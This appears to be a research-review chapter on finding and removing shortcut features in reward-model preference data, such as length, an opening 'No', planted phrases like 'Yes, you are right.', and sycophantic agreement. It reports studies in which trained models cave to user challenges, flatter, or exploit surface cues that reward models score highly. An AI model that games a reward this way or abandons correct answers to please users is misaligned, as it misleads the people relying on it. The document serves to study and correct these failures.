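A large language model that picks the preferred answer without seeing the question may be using knowledge rather than style. For example, it can tell that "Antibiotics will not clear up your cold" is true, whoever asks. Poliak and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that success from background knowledge about the world may be justifiable, but success from statistical quirks of the data is a problem. To separate the two, the developer can train a classifier too simple to know any medicine and test it on topics absent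 from its training data. High accuracy on those topics suggests that the classifier is relying on style.

A cleaner solution is to mix cases of colds and strep throat in equal numbers and write answers that don't name the illness. Each answer then wins half the time, so medical knowledge can't raise accuracy above 50% without the prompt.

A score of 50% does not show that the dataset is free of confounds either. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an artificial dataset of sentence pairs with one code word in each sentence. The two code words together always revealed the label, though neither did alone. They then looked for such combinations in SNLI. A classifier given only the second sentence of each pair reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, an image caption, raised that to 74.6%, although that noun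 should be useless by itself. With this one extra word, the classifier solved 15% of the examples that had seemed hard.

The antibiotics pairs could contain a similar combination. If every prompt about a cold begins "I've come down with" and every prompt about strep begins "My test shows", a reward model could match the opening phrase to the verdict without learning what either illness is. The developer can check for this by also giving the answers-only classifier one irrelevant feature of the prompt at a time, such as its first three words or its length, and seeing whether accuracy stays at 50%, as it should.

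### Finding features that nobody listed

An answers-only classifier can reveal that something gives the label away without revealing what it is. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, present a method that finds and names such features without a list drawn up in advance. It has three steps:

1. Convert each answer into an embedding (a long list of numbers that represents its content) and subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then re-describes each difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair.
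2. Have a language model read five pairs in which a feature is strong and describe what distinguishes the answers. A second model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
3. Estimate how each feature relates to the raters' choices, with the difference in word count as a control.

The first two steps need no labels. They produce a list of what the researchers call measurable preferences, the ways the two answers consistently differ and therefore everything a model could learn from the pairs. A developer could run these steps on the antibiotics pairs before paying any raters. If the list included "opens with a compliment" and "uses bullet points", the developer would need to revise the pairs. The third step identifies the expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer is chosen.

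The researchers applied the method to seven datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. The last column shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning, with length held equal.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | frames things optimistically and omits critique | +12 |
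| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |

The preference for optimism found in Community Alignment is the result most relevant to approval-seeking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no preference for agreement in the same dataset, but both findings can be right, because an answer can be relentlessly upbeat about a plan without endorsing any particular claim. A developer who measured only agreement would miss the preference for optimism.

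A feature's absence from the list is weak evidence that raters ignore it. The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672 across the datasets, while a trained reward model reached 0.766. On HH-RLHF, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The method also uses only the answers, so it can detect "you're absolutely right" but not when a plain sentence matches the user's opinion. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt and found that it didn't improve predictions, perhaps because answers often reveal what the user asked. The simple regression they used may also be partly responsible, since adding numbers for the prompt to numbers for the answers represents agreement between them poorly.

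The features correlate with the raters' choices but may not be the reasons for them. That matters less than usual here, because a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused anyone's choice.

### Pairs in which the shortcut points the wrong way

None of these checks involves the trained reward model. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a successful test with part of the input hidden shows that a cue exists, but not that models use it. Researchers usually check whether models use a cue by testing them on examples where it no longer predicts the label.

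Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test examples into those their captionless classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that the models relied heavily on the giveaways. The gap may overstate this reliance, because examples without giveaways may also be harder in other ways.

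A more direct check is to reverse the cue deliberately. *Judging by the Cover* includes 131 questions about misconceptions in which the false answer has the features typical of true ones (an opening negation, hedging and extra length) and the true answer is a bare assertion. A small Llama classifier trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs got only 26.7% of these questions right. A score that far below 50% means the classifier was following the cues, not merely failing to recognise the truth.

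For the antibiotics set, the developer would need pairs in which the honest answer is longer than the false one, pairs in which it is warmer, and pairs in which it does not begin with "No". The facts should stay the same in each version so that harder material can't cause a drop in accuracy. A reward model that had learned the intended distinction would score about as well on these pairs as on ordinary ones.

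### Changing what the user said

The next check is the crossed design. If reversing the user's view clearly changes one answer's lead over the other, in either direction, that counts against the intended reading.

A reward model that ignores the prompt altogether would pass that test perfectly. The developer therefore also needs to test a change to the prompt that should reverse the preference, such as replacing the cold with confirmed strep throat.

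Some reward models appear to ignore much of the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, took pairs that a strong public reward model had been trained on and replaced each prompt with others from the same dataset. The gaps between the two answers' scores stayed centred on their original values. The researchers explain that most pairs of answers appear under only one prompt in training, so a reward model can fit the data by judging the answers alone.

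They split the score gap into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. Let L(x) be the lead of one answer over the other under prompt x. The prompt-free part is the number m for which the average of σ(L(x) − m) over suitable prompts is one half. With two equally weighted prompts, m is simply the average of the two leads. Here are two invented reward models, with L as the lead of "Antibiotics will not clear it up" over "Antibiotics will clear it up":

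| | Lead when the user has a cold | Lead when the user has strep | Prompt-free part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the illness | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| Prefers "will not" | +3 | +2 | +2.5 |

A developer who tested only colds could not tell these two apart.

The result of Mao and colleagues is harder to interpret than this example because their replacement prompts are random. If the new prompt is about booking a holiday, neither antibiotics answer is relevant, and it's reasonable to still prefer the true one. *RMGAP* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the same four answers and having a language model write a realistic prompt to favour each one. The right choice then changes with the prompt, so a reward model that ignores the prompt must often be wrong.

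### Training again with one feature equalised

Retraining takes more compute, but it gives stronger evidence of where a preference came from. The developer trains one reward model on the original pairs and another on the same pairs with a single feature equalised, for example by giving both answers the same opening. A third model, trained on the original pairs with an equal number of unrelated edits, serves as a control. Each version needs several random seeds, since reward models that differ only in their seeds can disagree about new answers.

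If equalising the feature greatly improves accuracy on pairs where the feature favours the worse response, and the unrelated edits don't, the original reward model was relying on that feature. If accuracy on ordinary pairs also falls to about 50%, the model had learned little else. That is roughly what happened when Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length.

*Judging by the Cover* retrained nine kinds of classifier on its 476 remaining pairs. On the questions with reversed cues, the small Llama classifier's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, and five of the nine classifiers improved significantly. Accuracy on ordinary factual questions did not change detectably, so the discarded pairs had taught the classifiers little besides the shortcut. But 45.0% is still below chance, so the small Llama classifier still depended somewhat on the measurable cues, or on something related,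 after they were removed from the training pairs.

Changing labels can serve a similar purpose. In the Arena votes, Movva and colleagues found that people often chose an unsafe answer over a refusal. They swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores barely changed. This traces the fault to particular pairs, but it can't show what the model would have learned from a neutral dataset, because a swapped label rewards the opposite preference. The same limit applies when developers add pairs in which the answer with the suspect feature is always rejected, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

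### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tested a cheaper alternative that leaves the training data alone. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. As in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, the researchers subtracted the average list for answers without a feature from the average for answers with it. They scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction, p, and removed that direction from every new answer:

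h′ = h − (p · h) p.

Here p · h measures how far h extends along p, and removing that component gives h′. For example, if h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). In many reward models, the final score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, with weights u, so the removal changes the score by exactly −(p · h)(u · p). If u · p is zero, the score doesn't depend on the component of h along p, even if a classifier could predict the feature perfectly from h. Removal therefore tests whether the reward model uses the feature, not just whether it represents it.

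The researchers built a length direction from padded and concise correct answers to school mathematics problems, and an agreement direction from replies that accepted or rejected an answer the user had suggested. The table shows the effect of removing each direction separately. All results are from school mathematics.

| Reward model | Length removed: prefers a padded correct answer to a wrong one | Agreement removed: caves to a wrong suggestion | Agreement removed: accepts a right suggestion |
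|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 83.7% → 46.6% | 86.9% → 78.5% | 61.1% → 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 67.5% → 75.9% | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.0% → 81.4% | 25.2% → 22.3% | 35.3% → 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 56.2% → 75.5% | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 67.7% → 69.8% | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |

"Caves" covers questions the reward model would otherwise have got right, and "accepts" covers those it would otherwise have got wrong.

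Removing length worked well as a diagnosis. The older model's accuracy on padded answers fell from 83.7% to about chance, so its apparent skill with them had been a preference for long answers. The newer models, which had penalised padding, improved on padded answers, and their accuracy on concise ones changed by less than a point.

Removing agreement reduced caving in 17 of 20 cases across four datasets and five reward models, but it also reduced useful agreement in 18. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, caving fell from 59.6% to 42.2%, but useful agreement fell much further. AllenAI-Llama-8B caved more often and also rejected most correct suggestions, which looks more like damage to its judgement than reduced deference.

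Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is too entangled with useful signals for this kind of correction. In a further test that supports this conclusion, they trained classifiers on the same lists of numbers to tell whether a reply agreed with a right suggestion or a wrong one. These classifiers had AUCs from 0.491 to 0.771, while classifiers for length had AUCs from 0.837 to 1.000. One direction can hardly remove undeserved agreement if the reward model barely distinguishes it from deserved agreement.

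However, the conclusion may hold only for this way of building the direction. The researchers used examples that contrasted agreement with disagreement, not deserved with undeserved agreement, and they used only the final layer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that deserved and undeserved agreement separate in the middle layers of language models and partly merge again later. A failed removal at the final layer therefore doesn't prove that a reward model has no separate representation of sycophancy.

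Checks on a corrected reward model must also match how the developer will use it. In best-of-n selection, the reward model compares answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues applied Huang and colleagues' method, which subtracts a length trend, to sets of 64 answers per prompt. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.116. Removing the length direction lowered it to 0.04.

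### The checks applied to the antibiotics pairs

Suppose a developer has rewritten the 1,000 pairs about false beliefs so that the two answers in each pair match in length and warmth. Nobody has noticed that the honest answer opens with "No" in 700 pairs and the approval-seeking answer never does. A model that prefers answers opening with "No", and guesses when neither does, would pick the honest answer 85% of the time.

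All the scores below are invented. Except in the row for Movva and colleagues' method, each percentage comes from 200 test pairs, so its margin of error is at most about seven points.

| Check | What would count against the intended reading | Invented result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | clearly above 50% | 51% | Length does not give the label away |
| All surface features | clearly above 50% | 84% | Something in the form does |
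| Answers only, simple classifier, new topics | clearly above 50% | 85% | Other wording adds almost nothing |
| Answers only, large language model | unclear, since it may know the facts | 97% | Style and knowledge are mixed |
| Movva and colleagues' method | a leading feature unrelated to the verdict | "opens with a flat 'No'", in 70% of pairs | The opening is the likely giveaway |
| Reward model on similar pairs | a low score | 96% | Fits both the intended rule and the shortcut |
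| Only the false answer opens with "No" | far below the 96% | 38% | "No" often outweighs the facts |
| User's view reversed | a clear change in the lead | 0.1 points on average | Little preference for agreement or disagreement |
| Cold changed to strep, illness not named in the answers | the same answer still wins | in 70% of pairs | The reward model often ignores the illness |
| Retrained with openings equalised, tested where only the false answer has "No" | a much larger rise than in the control | 81%, against 40% for the control | The original relied on "No", but the pairs can teach more |
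| "No" direction removed, same test | a large rise | 74% | Much of the reliance lies along one direction |

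## Does training on controlled pairs teach the intended distinction?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train unwanted preferences out of the reward models they had measured. They took pairs from the models' training data in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected answer only. They made 500 pairs for sycophancy and 750 or 1,000 for each of the other features. They then retrained the models on one feature at a time and repeated the original test.

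On average, the retrained models disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of pairs, down from 39.4%. Two features account for most of that drop. All figures in the table are changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Preference for the answer with the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% confidence interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
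| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |

For sycophancy, disagreement between the reward models and people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute this to overcorrection, because the models had already chosen agreeable answers slightly less often than people did and were then trained to choose them even less. However, the interval is so wide that disagreement could equally have fallen.

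The point estimates do fit the explanation. If the retrained models only ever switched from the agreeable answer to the plain one, then 5.9 points of switches went against the human majority and 2.0 points went with it, which gives the net 7.9 and 3.8 in the table. About three in four switches would have been on pairs where most people preferred the agreeable answer. That is roughly what one would expect from training in which agreeable wording was always on the rejected side, because those pairs could not have taught the models when agreement was deserved.

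It is also unclear whether greater disagreement with human raters is bad here. Human taste is a sensible standard for jargon but a doubtful one for flattery, because a reward model that stopped rewarding flattery would disagree more with any raters who enjoyed it.

The design of the pairs may explain why preferences moved less for sycophancy than for jargon. The rejected answer had already lost to the chosen one before GPT-4o edited it, so these were not near-miss pairs, and the reward models had already trained on the original comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a pair's pull on the scores is one minus the probability the model already gives to the chosen answer. Suppose a reward model gives flattery half a point, and the chosen answer led by 3 points before GPT-4o added flattery to the other. The lead falls to 2.5, and the pull is 0.08. If the two answers had been identical apart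 from the flattery, the flattering one would have led by 0.5, and the pull would have been 0.62, about eight times as strong. The smaller number of sycophancy pairs probably also limited the change.

Training can reduce the preference for several unwanted features at once. When the researchers pooled 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, the preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, compared with 33.7% for people, and the preference for jargon fell from 47.5% to about 23%, compared with 20.9% for people. Scores on RewardBench, the general test, dropped by only about 0.9 points. The pool did not include pairs for structure or sycophancy. The researchers used the same GPT-4o instructions to produce the unwanted features in the training and test pairs, so some of the improvement may be specific to the way GPT-4o writes jargon. They also did not train a language model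 on the corrected scores.

### Planting a phrase and training it away

Three other studies made the problem easier to measure by deliberately adding a shortcut. Each added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to some answers in a preference dataset, then tried to train a reward model that would ignore it. A program can check for the phrase, so nobody has to judge what counts as flattery.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used questions in which the user suggests an answer but is unsure of it. A phrase agreeing with the user was added to the start of the chosen answer with 80% probability and the rejected answer with 20% probability. The researchers added a penalty to the usual training loss that grows as the score distributions of answers with and without the phrase diverge. One version of the penalty compares all answers at once, while a "conditional" version compares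 chosen and rejected answers separately. The conditional version makes more sense here because the phrase mostly accompanied better answers, so forcing the overall scores to match also discourages the model from scoring better answers higher.

They then trained language models on the scores and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.67% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.64% with the first correction, and 19.78% with the conditional one.

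This apparent large improvement doesn't show that the phrase became rare, because under the "all 50" threshold, a model that used the phrase in 49 answers out of 50 would count as free of it. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, 19.78% would correspond to a chance of about 97%, since 0.968^50 is about 0.2. Rates surely vary between prompts, so the true share of answers with the phrase could be much lower.

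The user's suggestion was also correct in all of these prompts, so "Yes, you are right" was true, and a model that stopped writing it did not become more honest.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) fixed this by including users who were wrong, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. The phrase opened the preferred answer 80% of the time when the user was right, and opened the rejected answer, which shared the user's mistake, 20% of the time when the user was wrong. The phrase therefore always accompanied real agreement with the user, but in training it appeared in preferred answers far more often than in rejected ones. If right and wrong users were equally common, agreement itself did not indicate which answer was better, much as in the crossed sets about colds and strep throat.

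Their method first trains a network to split its representation of each text into a part that varies with the phrase and a part that doesn't, then gives the reward model only the second part. They tested it on data in which the phrase was a progressively worse guide. Its lowest accuracy at any level was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model, 54% for the method of Wang and colleagues and 49% for random scores.

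The ranking is clear, but 63% is low for a choice between two answers. The researchers also trained a reward model on data without the phrase, and their method stayed within five points of its accuracy. So even without the shortcut, the reward model was right at most about 68% of the time at that level. It was built on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that encodes few of the facts in question, and removing a shortcut doesn't add them.

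Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added the phrase to HelpSteer3, a general preference dataset, apparently whether or not the user had made a claim. During training, a small classifier predicts from the reward model's internal representation which answer contains the phrase, and the method penalizes the reward model for making that prediction possible. For the test, they added the phrase only to the rejected answers. The table shows accuracy when 80% of the training data contained the phrase.

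| Share of planted phrases in chosen answers | Ordinary model: original test / phrase added | Corrected model: original test / phrase added |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% / 79.7% | 87.2% / 86.2% |
| 50% | 86.3% / 85.3% | 86.2% / 90.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% / 90.7% | 88.0% / 92.2% |

In the top row the correction worked well. Adding the phrase lowered the ordinary model's score by 6.7 points and the corrected model's by 1 point. The result is less reassuring in the bottom row, where the phrase had mostly appeared in rejected answers during training. The ordinary model learned to penalize the phrase, which raised its test score by 8.4 points. The corrected model's score also rose, by 4.2 points, although a model that ignored the phrase would have scored the same on both versions. The test adds the phrase only to the losing answers, so it can't distinguish a model that ignores flattery from one that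 has learned to penalize it.

All three studies show that a reward model can learn to rely less on a surface feature that has been named and labelled. That may be enough to fix a problem like honest answers that keep opening with "No". The studies provide much less evidence about approval-seeking, because none of them tested a paraphrase such as "Good thinking", or an answer that adopts the user's mistake without complimenting anyone. A reward model could ignore the labelled feature completely and still score both highly.

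Ng and colleagues also prove that, when nobody can name the unwanted feature, the method can in principle use judgments from several raters to recover the qualities they all care about and discard the rest. But the proof assumes that no unwanted feature influences every rater. If every rater likes compliments, the method would keep that preference as a shared human value. The researchers did not test this version.

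### A length penalty with side effects

A correction that removes the feature it targets may still change something else. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this "reward bias substitution", in which the language model stops exploiting one surface feature and starts exploiting another that tends to occur with it.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model. In some runs they subtracted a penalty for length:

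corrected score = original score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

They did four runs at each λ value of 0, 4 and 8. The table shows how the averages changed as the penalty increased.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

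Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the training had worked. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers suggest that because hedging takes words, a penalty on length discourages phrases like "I'm not certain, but", and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This is plausible, but it fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. The penalty may instead have cut short reasoning that had helped with open questions.

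Li and colleagues' training runs suggest that the side effects depend on the model. One Llama model averaged 61.4% across nine tests after training with a different length penalty, compared with 63.3% after training on an ordinary Skywork reward model. For that model, MMLU fell from 72.3% to 65.1% and a test of school mathematics from 84.6% to 76.0%, while TriviaQA fell by less than two points. For another Llama model, the two averages differed by only 0.4 points.

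The most relevant result for approval-seeking is that the penalised models showed no statistically significant change in how often they gave in to a user. That is mildly reassuring for a developer who wants shorter answers. But one small model and four runs per setting can't rule out a modest effect, and the researchers' measure of giving in would not detect extra praise.

### Why a fixed set of answers can't certify a correction

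Most tests of reward models use a set of answers collected in advance. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed from such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

An example adapted from their proof shows why. Suppose a reward model adds up three things: length, praise and true quality, each measured in standard deviations. The correction removes length from the sum. A developer then trains four different language models on the corrected scores. Their answers differ only in how length goes together with praise and with quality. If the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a strength of 1, the correction changes the results of training by

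change in praise = −(correlation of length with praise)

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality).

| Starting model's correlation of length with praise | With quality | Change in praise | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | better answers, but more praise |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | praise replaces length, and quality falls |
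| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and collected answers, so the scores on those answers are also the same. The rows differ in the kind of answer each language model tends to write, which can't be learned from the collected answers. In the third row, the starting model's short answers were its most gushing ones, so once long answers lost their advantage, training favoured short answers full of praise. The same could happen with the answers in Keough's audit, where the most sycophantic replies to users who demanded praise were short and effusive.

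Rankings also don't reflect the size of the scores. If a correction doubles every score, the reward model still ranks the answers in every pair the same way, but the language model trained on it will move further from its starting point.

The proof doesn't apply if the collected answers come from the starting model. A tester could then estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when training moves the model far from those answers.

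The remedy is to train a language model, or at least use best-of-n selection, with both the original and the corrected scores, then compare the resulting answers on quality and every surface feature that might have changed. The researchers prove that this separates the four outcomes, but that is nearly true by definition because those same measurements define the outcomes. The practical advice, which is more useful, is to try at least two starting models from different families and to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy even when the correction targeted only one of them. The test covers only the features the tester chose to measure.

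Few developers of corrections check whether the trained model improves without gaining a new bias. Of the 30 published methods the researchers reviewed, five made the trained model worse in at least one reported setting. For another twelve, the developers tested a trained model and found an improvement, but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. For the remaining thirteen, they did not measure the trained model's quality.

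A pooled test can miss how a length correction affects the scores of answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues' correction did not weaken the average link between length and score among such answers. Lamparth and colleagues report that, after the correction, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt on general requests from AlpacaEval. For three of them, this preference was stronger than their earlier preference in either direction. On school mathematics, the same four favoured longer answers more than before. In best-of-n selection, the correction lowered the length-controlled win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others, and in one case it lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

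### Equal agreement in the pairs, more caving afterwards

The problems discussed so far come from incompletely correcting a visible feature of the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes a case in which visible agreement was already balanced, but the trained model still became much more sycophantic.

The researchers studied OLMo-3-7B, a language model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions, all of which it answered correctly, and then challenged each answer with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimisation and 32% of the time afterwards.

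A language model graded every pair and found almost no evidence for the most obvious explanation, that the training data rewarded agreement. About 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one answer in a pair endorsed the user's premise, that answer was chosen 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. Anyone reading the pairs would have expected them to teach the intended distinction.

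The researchers traced most of the increase to about half of the data, in which Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected answer. The larger model gave in to challenges 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. OLMo trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time according to the paper's main text and 38.1% according to its detailed results. The rate was 0.6% when the researchers reversed the chosen and rejected labels.

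Their explanation starts from the formula behind direct preference optimisation. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y)),

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the first and second model would write answer y. Training then favours whatever the first model is more likely to write than the second. If that lesson carries over to situations missing from the data, it could include giving in to a challenge. Other results fit this account. Six related methods that also learn from contrasts raised the rate to between 32% and 45%, while simply imitating the chosen answers raised it only to 21%.

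Filtering out 60,000 pairs did not reduce caving, although the same technique had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000. The researchers also could not find a subset that caused much more caving than a random one of the same size. They conclude that the signal that causes caving is spread thinly across the whole dataset.

### Did the models pass on sycophancy, or something else?

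Answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and a 0.6-billion-parameter model are likely to differ in accuracy, length and layout, not just in how readily the models give in. To limit such differences, the researchers used two models from the same family in each experiment. However, they describe no step that matched the answers for length or layout, so both remain possible explanations.

Training passed the writers' style on to the model. After training on pairs in which Qwen3-0.6B wrote the preferred reply, OLMo often gave such wordy replies to multiple-choice questions that it reached the length limit before naming an option. When Qwen3-32B wrote the other reply in each pair, 21% of OLMo's replies contained no usable answer, compared with 2% before training.

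The study reports that the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' rates of giving in explains 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. But in most of the pairings, the larger model was also the more sycophantic one. As a further check, the table shows three pairings in both directions, including two in which the larger model was not the more sycophantic one. OLMo's rate before this training was 12.5%.

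| Writer of chosen answers (rate of giving in) | Writer of rejected answers (rate of giving in) | OLMo's rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |

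The OLMo-2 rows support the researchers, since the smaller model gave in more often and preferring its answers raised OLMo's rate. The rows with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B point the other way. The two models gave in about equally often, with the larger one slightly firmer, yet preferring the larger one's answers doubled OLMo's rate and preferring the smaller one's nearly halved it. Across all 16 pairings in the detailed results, the rule "the rate rises if the more sycophantic model wrote the chosen answers" gets the direction right 14 times, as does the rule "the rate rises if the larger model wrote them". Something about the writers clearly passed to OLMo, but the experiments don't establish that it was sycophancy rather than a feature that comes with size, such as better, longer or differently arranged answers.

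The measure is also narrow. When the challenge named a particular wrong option ("No, the answer is B"), OLMo gave in 97.5% of the time before this training and 96.7% afterwards, so there was no increase. The version trained on reversed labels, which scored 0.6% on the original measure, still gave in to 81.7% of these specific challenges. It had learned to resist a vague "Are you sure?" without learning to stick to the truth reliably.

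Matching how much the two answers in a pair agree with the user does not guarantee a neutral effect on the trained model. The researchers suggest taking chosen and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy, perhaps by drawing on a large pool. Their result with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B suggests that similar rates are not enough, which strengthens the case for having one model write both answers. The ratio p_C/p_R then compares a model with itself under two instructions, so most of the model's habits cancel out.

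Matching length and layout would remove two possible causes of the effect but could leave others. In the antibiotics example, a developer might take honest answers from one model and false ones from another, trim both to 23 words of plain prose, and have raters confirm that the tone is the same. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to recognise the first model's writing.

The number of training pairs also matters. Training on 10,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models raised OLMo's rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%, and it took about 75,000 pairs to match the full effect. Zhang and colleagues created a strong preference for bold type with only a few hundred pairs, because the cue was the same in every pair. In a handmade set of 1,000 pairs, a repeated compliment or a telltale "No" is therefore a more pressing risk than traces of the writer's character. Those traces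 become a concern when a developer uses two different models to generate tens of thousands of pairs.
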